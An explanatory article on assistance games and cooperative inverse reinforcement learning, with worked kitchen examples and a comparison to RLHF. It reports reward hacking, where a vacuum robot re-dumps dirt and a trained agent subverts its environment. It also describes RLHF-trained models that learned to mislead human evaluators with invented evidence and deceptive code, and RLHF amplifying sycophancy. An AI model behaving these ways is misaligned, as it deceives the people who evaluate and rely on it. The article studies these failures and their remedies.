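# Assistance games: how a person can communicate hard-to-specify goals to a more capable assistant

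## Why goals are hard to hand over, and the ideas needed to model it

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine both work toward the person's goal, but only the person knows what the goal is. Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in 2016 under another name. They were studying the practical problem that a user may be unable to write down exactly what she wants from a machine, even if the machine can do far more than she can.

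A robot vacuum cleaner shows how writing down a goal can go wrong. Suppose its designer rewards it for cleaning up dirt, because weighing dirt is easier than measuring how clean the floor is, which is what the owner cares about. The robot then scores highest by cleaning up some dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again, over and over. Russell and Norvig (1995) gave an early version of this example in a footnote to their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, in which a clever agent brings in a fresh load of dirt every morning. They warned that "you often get what you ask for". OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes the same kind of failure in a trained agent, which subverted its environment to collect reward signals at the expense of other measures of success.

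Researchers call this reward hacking, and it has become less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But even a machine that never exploits a loophole has to find out what the person wants when her instructions don't cover a case.

Writing longer instructions only partly solves the problem. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, says that in the usual way of building AI, people define an objective and the machine does the rest. He sees very little chance that people can define objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a coffee-making robot that chooses beans and equipment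 based on its owner's written ranking of drinks. To free up money for better equipment, it buys beans from black-market growers who damage the environment. The coffee improves a little, but the owner, who never thought to mention the law or the environment, is worse off. Greater capability makes such errors more harmful, because people give capable machines more consequential work and because these machines are better at finding gaps between the stated goal and the intended one.

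### States, rewards and policies

A kitchen example illustrates the basic terms. A person wants a hot drink in the morning, and an assistant can make it for her. (Many papers call the two "human" and "robot".) A *state* describes everything about the world that matters for the task, which here is whether the counter is empty, has coffee on it or has tea on it. The assistant's *actions* are to brew coffee, brew tea or wait. A *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action, here 10 for serving the drink she wants and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "if the counter is empty, brew coffee".

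These pieces, together with a rule for how actions change the state, make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The rule can involve chance. If the coffee machine jams one time in ten, brewing coffee puts a cup on the counter with probability 0.9 and leaves the counter empty with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the world came to be in that state. An MDP also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it earns on average:

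$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. An optimal policy has the highest value. With γ = 0.9 and a machine that never jams, serving coffee to a coffee drinker straight away is worth 10, and waiting one step before serving it is worth 9.

### Beliefs about a hidden goal

In an MDP the decision-maker sees the whole state. The assistant in the kitchen does not know whether the person wants coffee or tea, and so it cannot tell which action earns the 10. Let θ, the *goal parameter*, stand for this missing fact. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, covers the case by making θ a part of the state that the assistant cannot see. The assistant receives observations whose probabilities depend on the true state, and from them it maintains a *belief*, a probability for each possible hidden state. Bayes'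 rule tells it how to revise the belief after an observation $o$:

$$P(\theta \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(o \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

In words, the new probability of each goal is its old probability times the probability of seeing $o$ if that were the goal, rescaled so that the new probabilities sum to one. A classic result about POMDPs is that the belief contains all the information from the past that matters for acting optimally. A policy for a POMDP can therefore be a rule that maps beliefs to actions.

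The assistant's best evidence about θ is what the person does. Say that she is half awake and takes down one of two tins, coffee or tea. To learn from this, the assistant needs the term $P(o \mid \theta)$, which here means a model of how people with a given goal choose. A model in which she never errs would be too brittle, since one slip would rule out her true goal for good. The usual assumption is that she is *Boltzmann-rational*: she chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value,

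$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a';\theta)}}$$

Here $Q(a;\theta)$ is the value of option $a$ to a person with goal θ, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always chooses the best. For two tins, the formula gives these chances that a coffee drinker takes down the coffee:

| Value of coffee to her | Value of tea to her | β | Chance that she takes the coffee |
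|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.1 | 55% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 73% |

When tea is worth 8 to her, she takes the wrong tin 45% of the time, compared with 27% when it is worth nothing, so she makes a mistake less often when she would lose more by it. Doubling the values while halving β leaves these rates unchanged. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that, in general, choices can reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. An observer therefore cannot tell from erratic choices alone whether a person is careless or has weak preferences.

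The formula follows from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed for human choice, together with the assumption that an option's appeal grows exponentially with its reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists further justifications, including a model of people who must spend energy to work out which option is best, but also argues for looking at alternatives. The formula has a known defect in how it handles duplicates, which *LESS is More* (2020) takes up. If a second, identical coffee tin is put on the shelf, the predicted chance that the coffee drinker takes coffee rises from 73% to 84%, though her tastes haven't changed. β also doesn't have to be the same number for everything a person does. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from people's comparisons of model outputs, proposes varying it with the expected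 reliability of each piece of feedback.

With β = 0.1, a coffee drinker takes down the coffee tin with probability 0.73 and a tea drinker with probability 0.27. If the assistant starts with even odds and sees her take down the coffee tin, its belief that she is a coffee drinker rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If she does the same the next morning, it rises to 0.88. An assistant that had started at 0.2, perhaps because most people in the house drink tea, would have reached only 0.40 after the first morning.

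The belief also determines what the assistant should do. At even odds, brewing either drink immediately earns 5 on average. If the assistant instead waits one step, sees which tin she takes and brews what is in it, it will be right 73% of the time, which is worth about 6.6 after discounting. Waiting is therefore better, even though it earns nothing itself. If the assistant had started with a belief of 0.9 in coffee, it would still choose coffee after seeing her take the tea tin, so brewing coffee immediately would earn 9 on average, while waiting would earn 8.1.

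### Inverse reinforcement learning and its two flaws

Working back from tins to tastes is a small case of *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. Planning looks for good behaviour given a reward function, while IRL does the reverse, assuming that the observed behaviour is good at earning some reward and looking for the reward function. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first of the field's standard methods and identified a lasting difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. The paper's remedy was a rule of thumb, to prefer reward functions under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. Later Bayesian versions keep a probability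 distribution over reward functions and usually model the person with the Boltzmann formula.

IRL offers a simple way to hand over a goal without writing it down. The machine watches the person, infers her reward function and maximises it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in this plan.

One problem is that the machine adopts the person's reward function as its own. People's behaviour in the morning shows a strong desire for coffee, and a robot that learned this desire and acted on it would get itself a coffee. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell extended the example to a whole morning routine, in which the robot learns to wash its own face. The person wants the robot to make her coffee while she washes her face. The designer can easily solve this by fixing the machine's objective as reward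 *for the person*, so that learning about her only improves the machine's estimate of that reward.

The other flaw is the assumption that the person behaves as she would if nobody were watching. IRL treats her actions as an efficient way to do the task, but an efficient demonstration can teach poorly. Someone who makes a cup of coffee quickly doesn't show where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot has stood too long on the hotplate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and point these things out. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or try making a cup under guidance and get it wrong. None of this fits the standard IRL set-up, in which the learner is a passive observer and the person has no reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell remarked in the interview that under plain IRL a person cannot describe her goals to a system in words and can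 only show it how she would like it to talk.

This flaw is harder to fix than the problem of the robot wanting coffee, because it concerns the person's behavior. If she knows that a machine will act on what it sees, a slower or more deliberate action may serve her better than the efficient one, and an algorithm that assumes she acts efficiently will misinterpret it.

### From hidden goals to assistance games

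*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) already avoided the mistake of the coffee-drinking robot. It defined the *hidden-goal MDP*, in which a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open, and then takes turns with an assistant. The assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions, so the model is a POMDP whose only hidden part is her goal. All rewards are measured from her point of view, and the assistant may always choose to do nothing. The paper explicitly distinguishes assisting from imitating, since people expect a secretary to learn about them but not usually to replace them. In tests with human subjects in two game-like environments and on the task of finding folders on a desktop computer, the assistants substantially reduced the users' effort.

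The person in a hidden-goal MDP still does not teach. Her policy is a fixed part of the environment, a set of probabilities for what she does in each state given her goal, and Fern and colleagues assume that she is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". In the kitchen, she would reach for the tin in the same way whether the assistant had no idea what she drinks or had served her coffee for ten years. A real person would hold the tin up for a new assistant, but not for one who already knew what she drinks. An ordinary POMDP cannot represent the way her behaviour depends on the assistant's beliefs, because its observations depend only on the state of the world.

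Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the person a second decision-maker. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL, the person and the assistant are two players who share one reward function, but only the person sees θ. Her teaching and the assistant's learning both raise the shared reward, so the designer doesn't need to reward either separately. The hidden-goal MDP is a special case in which the person's policy is fixed in advance.

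The name "assistance game" came later than "CIRL" and covers more cases. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation treats CIRL as the base case of a wider class of assistance games, which can also include games where the person is still finding out what she likes. Papers from 2026 routinely use the wider name. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) applies it to a human and a robot who take turns building with blocks, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) applies it to a repeated game in which the person's preference can change between rounds.

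### The contrast with employers and employees

Economists had long studied a problem that looks much the same, the *principal–agent problem*, in which a principal such as an employer wants an agent such as an employee to act on her behalf. The principal sets incentives to bring this about, but they often fail. Steven Kerr collected examples in a 1975 article, "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". Universities, for instance, reward students for good grades while society hopes they will gain knowledge, and some students respond with organised cheating.

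An employee has interests of her own, and would still have them if the employer described the job perfectly, so economists look for pay and penalties that make the employer's interest hers as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine, by contrast, has no prior interests. If anyone could state the correct reward function, an engineer could program it in, so the misalignment comes entirely from the fact that the machine lacks information that the person has. The task is then to convey that information rather than to design incentives.

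The contrast is less clear for machines as people usually build them. Once a designer has given the vacuum robot a reward for collecting dirt, its objective conflicts with the owner's, much as an employee's might. This is why Hadfield-Menell kept the economists' term in the title of his dissertation. An assistance game removes the conflict by assumption, because the assistant's payoff is the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Building a machine that meets this assumption is a separate problem.

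## What an assistance game is, exactly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a Markov game, which is an MDP with more than one player, in which both players receive the same reward. They write it as

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

where the superscripts H and R stand for "human" and "robot", here the person and the assistant. The kitchen with the two tins is small enough to write out in full:

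| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | States of the world | Empty counter, coffee on the counter, tea on the counter |
| $A^H$ | The person's actions | Take down the coffee tin, take down the tea tin, do nothing |
| $A^R$ | The assistant's actions | Brew coffee, brew tea, wait |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | Probability of each next state | Brewing at an empty counter puts that drink on it, and nothing else changes the state |
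| $\Theta$ | Possible goal parameters | Coffee, tea |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | Shared reward | 10 when the assistant brews drink θ at an empty counter, otherwise 0 |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | Prior over starting states and goals | The counter starts empty, and coffee and tea are equally likely |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor | 0.9 |

The assistant knows the formula for $R$, including that a coffee drinker gets a reward of 10 from coffee. It lacks only the value of θ, which can be anything that determines the reward. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programming task in which θ is a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

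Play goes as follows.

1. Chance draws a starting state and a θ from $P_0$. The person sees θ and the assistant does not, but both know $P_0$.
2. Both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time.
3. Both receive the reward for that state and those actions, and each sees what the other did.
4. Chance draws the next state according to $T$, and play returns to step 2.

Although both players receive the reward, the assistant cannot use it to work out θ, because its policy $\pi^R$ takes as input only the states and actions so far. The person's policy $\pi^H$ takes these and θ. An assistant that has just brewed tea therefore can't learn from the reward whether the person wanted tea. In some later versions, such as the one in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the assistant sees the reward after each round and can learn from it.

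The value of a pair of policies is the discounted reward that it earns on average, over chance events in the world and over the goals that the person might have:

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The average covers all goals, so a pair that always serves coffee immediately has a value of 5 in the kitchen, even if the person there loves coffee.

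### Optimal pairs, best responses and equilibria

An *optimal policy pair* is a pair with the highest value of $J$, which is the best the players could do if they agreed on a plan before the person saw θ. In the kitchen game's optimal pair, the person takes down the tin of the drink she wants while the assistant waits, and the assistant then brews what is in the tin. This is worth 9. Because the players move simultaneously, the assistant has seen nothing when it first acts. Brewing at that point earns 5 on average, so no plan earns more than 9. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses the same elements but lets the person move first within each step, which would make the kitchen game worth 10.

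A player's *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward when the other player's policy is fixed. If the half-awake person takes down the right tin 73% of the time, the assistant's best response is to wait one step and brew what she took down, which is worth about 6.6. If she never touches the tins, its best response is to brew something immediately, which is worth 5. Fixing her policy leaves only one decision-maker, so finding the assistant's best response means solving a POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP. The person can also have a best response to the assistant. If its policy is to wait and then brew what she takes down, her best response is to take down the right tin every time, which raises the value from about 6.6 to 9.

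In an *equilibrium*, each policy is a best response to the other. (Hadfield-Menell calls this a "pedagogic equilibrium" in his dissertation.) Every optimal pair is an equilibrium, since a player who could improve on it alone would raise the shared reward above its maximum. But an equilibrium may be far from optimal. Suppose the assistant always brews coffee immediately and the person never touches the tins. She has no reason to start, because the coffee is ready before a tin could make any difference, and the assistant has no reason to wait, because waiting would give it no new information. This pair of policies is therefore an equilibrium, even though it earns them 5 when they could earn 9.

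Improving one policy at a time until nothing changes does not always find the optimal pair. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, discuss this procedure for teams of controllers and note that its result is "in general, not globally optimal". In the kitchen, the procedure reaches 9 if it starts from the careless person, but stays at 5 if it starts from the person who ignores the tins.

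Hadfield-Menell proves that CIRL games can have such poor equilibria even when the person could communicate better without giving up any reward. In his construction, a robot watches a person cross a map and then acts alone. She is equally likely to like or dislike lava, but her preference doesn't affect which routes across this map are best for her, and several are equally good. If she picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and can only guess when it later has to choose between a region with lava and one without. Neither can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone, because her route carries no information and the robot ignores it. They would do better if one route meant that she likes lava and another that she doesn't.

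### Two signals and two conventions

The lava example leaves open which route should mean what. A one-round game shows why this matters. Say that the person is on the phone and can communicate only by setting out a red mug or a blue one, after which the assistant brews coffee or tea. The mug itself makes no difference to the reward, which is 10 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one. Each player has four policies, and the sixteen combinations earn these averages:

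| Person's policy | Assistant: red means coffee, blue means tea | Assistant: red means tea, blue means coffee | Assistant: always coffee | Assistant: always tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for coffee, blue for tea | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Red for tea, blue for coffee | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Always red | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always blue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the pairs are optimal, and the red mug means opposite things in them. Nothing in the tuple favours one over the other. If each player picks one of the two codes by tossing a coin, they match half the time and earn 5 on average, no more than if the assistant had ignored the mugs. If they settle on different codes, she gets the wrong drink every time.

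For this reason Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing an optimal policy pair is not the same as solving the game. An assistant that works with real people has to act without knowing which policy a person is following. Their paper mentions in a footnote that there may be several optimal pairs and leaves the problem to future work. One of its reviewers asked for more discussion.

Ordinary actions often have a natural meaning. Suppose the person signals with the two tins instead of the mugs, and having the right tin on the counter is worth an extra 1 because it saves the assistant a search. The obvious code, the coffee tin for coffee, now earns 11, and the reversed code still earns 10. The poor equilibria disappear, because she takes down the right tin for the extra 1 and the assistant can then tell from it which drink she wants. The reversed code is still an equilibrium, because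 if the assistant reads the tins backwards and she alone switches to the obvious code, she gets the wrong drink.

Players can also develop a convention by playing together. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, counts such conventions among the results of modelling assistance as a game. Each player can also use experience to learn the convention separately, as in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, although the guarantees proved there are better if the players share a code from the start.

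### An imagined coordinator

Finding even one optimal pair of strategies looks difficult, because each player's best action depends on what the other knows and will do. Nayyar and colleagues turn many such problems into a problem for a single decision-maker. In their illustration, two controllers see the same shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A controller can see four combinations of bits, which gives it 2⁴ = 16 strategies, so a brute-force search has to compare 16 × 16 = 256 pairs.

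A hypothetical coordinator sees only the shared bit and gives each controller a rule for turning its private bit into an action. Each controller has four possible rules, so there are 16 pairs of rules. The coordinator can choose the best pair separately for each value of the shared bit, so the search compares only 32 pairs. This covers every pair of strategies for the controllers, because each corresponds to a plan the coordinator could follow.

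Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this idea to CIRL, where it works especially well because the players share all information except θ. Each step of the coordinator's problem has four parts.

1. The coordinator looks at the state and at all past actions, which both players can see as well. It cannot see θ.
2. It gives the assistant an action. The assistant has no private information, so it needs no rule.
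3. It gives the person a rule that lists one action for each possible θ, such as "if you want coffee, take down the coffee tin, and if you want tea, take down the tea tin".
4. The person looks up her own θ in the rule and acts. The coordinator sees the action and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ.

Under the rule in this example, the assistant can tell what she wants from the single tin she takes down. If her rule were instead to take down the coffee tin whatever she wanted, the assistant would learn nothing from seeing her do it. What the assistant can learn from an action therefore depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

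The coordinator is a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, so it faces a POMDP. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a goal, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, or six in the kitchen example.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the coordinator can achieve exactly what the two players can. For any policy of the person's, the coordinator can work out from the shared history what she would do under each θ, and give her that list as a rule. Conversely, each player sees everything the coordinator sees, so each can privately repeat the coordinator's calculation and carry out their own part of the result. The assistant can compute the person's rule without knowing θ, and it does not have to follow that rule. This answers a reviewer of the paper, who objected that the assistant could not repeat the calculation because the coordinator's choices include a rule for the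 person.

A POMDP policy can be optimal using only the belief as its memory, so some optimal pair of policies has the assistant choose its actions from the current state and its belief, while the person chooses hers from those two and θ. In the kitchen example, the assistant only has to remember the probability that she wants coffee.

The person may need to keep track of that number too. Suppose the kitchen game repeats every morning with the same θ, and taking down a tin takes her a little effort. She should do it on the first morning and then stop, because the assistant now knows what she drinks. The counter is empty and her goal is the same on both mornings, so she can only choose differently by taking the assistant's belief into account. Laidlaw and colleagues assume for simplicity that her policy depends only on the state and θ, and they cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal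 policy has this form. That paper's result is weaker because it lets her policy depend on the assistant's belief as well, and the repeated kitchen game shows that the belief cannot always be left out.

### What the coordinator saves

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied the general problem, in which several agents work toward a common reward and each sees only its own observations. They proved that with two or more agents, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$. In the worst case, any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time, which grows like $2^{2^n}$. For a POMDP with a finite number of steps, known exact methods need only exponential time.

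The difference comes from what the coordinator has to track. In the general problem, its hidden state includes each agent's private history of observations. An agent that makes one private yes-or-no observation per step has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. In a CIRL game, the person makes only one private observation, of θ, at the start, so the hidden state never grows.

This still takes a lot of computation, because the coordinator has to choose an action for the assistant and, for each possible goal, an action for the person. Hadfield-Menell counts $|A^R| \cdot |A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ possible choices at each step. That is 3 × 3² = 27 in the kitchen example, but it would be 177,147 with ten goals and the same actions. Later algorithms avoid searching through most of these choices.

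The coordinator is also only a device for calculation. The reduction computes both policies together, as if someone could program the person as well as the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly infeasible, though they suggest the computed policies might help train people as teachers. The players still have to reach the same convention on their own.

### The objective, the uncertainty and the evidence

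Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of CIRL, proposed three principles for designing AI systems in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he presents assistance games as a more precise form of these principles. Each principle matches a part of the definition of an assistance game that constrains the assistant's design.

The principle about objectives is that the machine should aim only to realise human preferences. The shared reward $R$ represents this aim in the game. The assistant gets no separate reward for praise, for staying switched on or for having accurate beliefs. Learning increases its reward only when it leads to better help, so an assistant that is already 90% sure the person wants coffee brews it without waiting to see a tin. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard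 method for training chatbots, in which a system learns to give answers that people rate highly. Such a system can gain by fooling its raters, whereas the assistant in an assistance game gains nothing from a person's false belief that she got what she wanted.

Russell's next principle is that the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are. In the game, this means $P_0$ must assign nonzero probability to more than one goal. If it assigned all the probability to coffee, the machine would be the usual kind, which pursues a fixed objective whether or not it is the right one.

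The remaining principle is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences. In the game, that behaviour is the person's actions. Without this evidence, the assistant's uncertainty would make little difference. As Russell points out, a machine that can never learn more about its objective may as well act on the average of the possible objectives. An assistant that is evenly split between coffee and tea and will never see the person would act exactly like a machine with a fixed reward of 5 for either drink. It would act differently only if it expected to learn something, which would give it a reason to wait, watch or ask.

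### Assumptions in the definition

The 2016 definition builds in several assumptions about the person and her goal, some of which later models drop.

- There is only one person. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, let the assistant act for several people who want different things, and each of them may then have a reason to mislead it.
- She knows her goal from the start. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026), a retrospective on a paper that drops this assumption, calls it "very weird", since people often cannot tell whether they like a food such as durian until they have tried it.
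- Her goal stays the same throughout the game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows a different goal in each round, as long as the sequence of goals does not react to how the players behave.
- Both players know the same prior. This lets the person work out what the assistant believes at any moment. One reviewer of the 2016 paper found the assumption strange and suggested reading $P_0$ simply as the assistant's own initial belief.
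- The true goal is one of the possibilities that the assistant considers, because chance draws it from $P_0$.
- Both players see the whole state of the world and each other's actions.

The definition does not assume that the person acts sensibly. Her policy can be any function of θ and what she has seen, including one that ignores the tins or picks them at random. Researchers make assumptions about how well she plays when they compute an optimal pair of policies or an equilibrium, or choose a model of her for the assistant to respond to.

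## Helping while learning, compared with learning the goal first

The usual alternative to an assistance game is to learn the goal first and then act on it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes an early plan of this kind as very naive. The plan was to apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function that represents human values, and then train an AI to maximise it.

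The best-known two-stage method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which developers use to train chatbots. People look at pairs of responses from a language model and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each response. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the general method as two repeated phases, reward learning and reinforcement learning.

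Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1. For example, if raters choose one response over another 73% of the time, the formula gives the preferred response a reward 1 higher than the other's.

### Two-stage learning as a restricted assistance game

In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah, lead author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), described what he calls reward learning as a system with two modules. The first interacts with the person and forms a belief about her reward function. The second uses this belief to act so as to maximise expected reward, and cannot ask her anything more.

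Learning the goal first is equivalent to playing an assistance game in which all the learning must come before all the acting, and during the learning phase the players may do nothing but communicate. Any plan available to a system that learns the goal first is therefore also available to an assistant in the unrestricted game. Lifting the restrictions can't lower the best achievable reward, though it can make the best plan much harder to find.

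The restrictions also limit how the acting module can respond to uncertainty. Because it can never learn more about the reward function, it may as well act on the average of the possible reward functions, as Russell pointed out about any such machine. Shah mentions that a designer could make the module more cautious by having it maximise the worst-case reward or the fifth percentile, but it would still be unable to learn more.

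Shah compares what systems do once they are running, not how people train them. He points out that developers could use human feedback to train a system that then behaves like an assistant in an assistance game. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, write that RLHF "can be seen as an algorithm for solving assistance games". A chatbot trained with RLHF can ask a user what she means, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual form of RLHF discourages such questions, because raters judge one response at a time and the benefit of a question comes later in the conversation.

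### A pie for Alice

In Shah's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it before Alice comes home, then ask her which filling she wants and finish the pie.

To see what this plan gains, suppose that the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another hour, and Alice will be home in an hour. The right pie is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, each flavour is equally likely, and every hour of delay multiplies the value by 0.9.

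| Plan | Pie ready after | Chance of the right filling | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling and start now | 2 hours | 1/3 | 2.7 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then start | 3 hours | 1 | 7.3 |
| Make the crust, ask her, then fill and bake | 2 hours | 1 | 8.1 |

A two-stage system can guess or wait, depending on whether its learning phase ends before Alice gets home. It cannot make the crust first, because it would have to act in the kitchen before asking a question, then choose a later action based on the answer.

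Alternating between the modules, with perhaps ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't solve the problem. Shah says that people often suggested this, but that the modules still work separately. It might succeed by luck with the pie, because every pie starts with a crust. But suppose there is pastry for only one pie, and adding the filling while rolling out the crust saves half an hour. An acting module that treats its present belief as final will add a filling at once, since a random pie is worth 2.8 after an hour and a half and 2.7 after two hours. When Alice comes home and the learning module can ask her, there is a two-in-three chance that the pastry already contains the wrong fruit.

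A separate learning module also has trouble choosing its questions. Shah imagines a new household robot that asks its owner a reasonable question, when she likes to have dinner, but later asks what colour she would paint her house and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All the answers would tell it something about θ. To see that the dinner question is more useful, the robot has to predict which situations it will have to act in, and that is the acting module's job. An assistant that learns and plans together can put off the question about aliens until it expects to need the answer.

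Sometimes the assistant can help without asking. Shah describes a robot that starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is safe whatever the person wants. It then sees her collecting the ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. In standard IRL, the robot would first have to observe a complete demonstration, usually with the person operating it by remote control, and could help only on a later occasion. To help halfway through the first pie, the robot must already know a good deal about kitchens and what people tend to want in them.

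### When the reward is approval

RLHF has another weakness besides timing. Its reward model predicts what people approve of, so a system can get a higher reward either by doing better work or by making its work look better.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how far human approval can diverge from quality in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

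| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from ratings on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward imitating how evaluators test programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

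Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors.

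RLHF can also increase *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a slight bias among raters into a large one in the model. In their idealised analysis, training with strength $k$ reweights the model's original responses according to the learned reward $r$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)}$$

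Suppose a model agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Raters prefer any agreeing response to any correcting one 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder or because they share the misconception. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives agreement a reward 0.41 higher than correction. Training at strength 1 raises agreement from 20% to 27%, and at strength 5 to 65%.

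To find out how common such a bias is in practice, Shapira and his co-authors took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring response from larger batches increased agreement on these prompts and reduced it on the others, so optimising a learned reward can also make a model more truthful.

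The problem has occurred in products people use. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, notes that OpenAI had to roll back updates that made its models overly flattering.

### Scoring by the true goal

An assistance game scores the robot on whether it makes the pie Alice wanted, so convincing her that an apple pie is cherry earns it no reward. Results from Wen and colleagues support this reasoning. Models they trained on correctness were correct more often than models trained on predicted approval, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

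Outside such benchmarks, a developer usually has no direct access to the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how an assistance game for training chatbots might work without it. A written description of a task serves as θ. One language model reads the description and plays the person. The assistant talks with this simulated person but cannot see the description. When the conversation ends, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant has completed the task. For programming, tests hidden from the simulated person could replace the judge. An assistant that merely fooled the simulated person would still get a low score.

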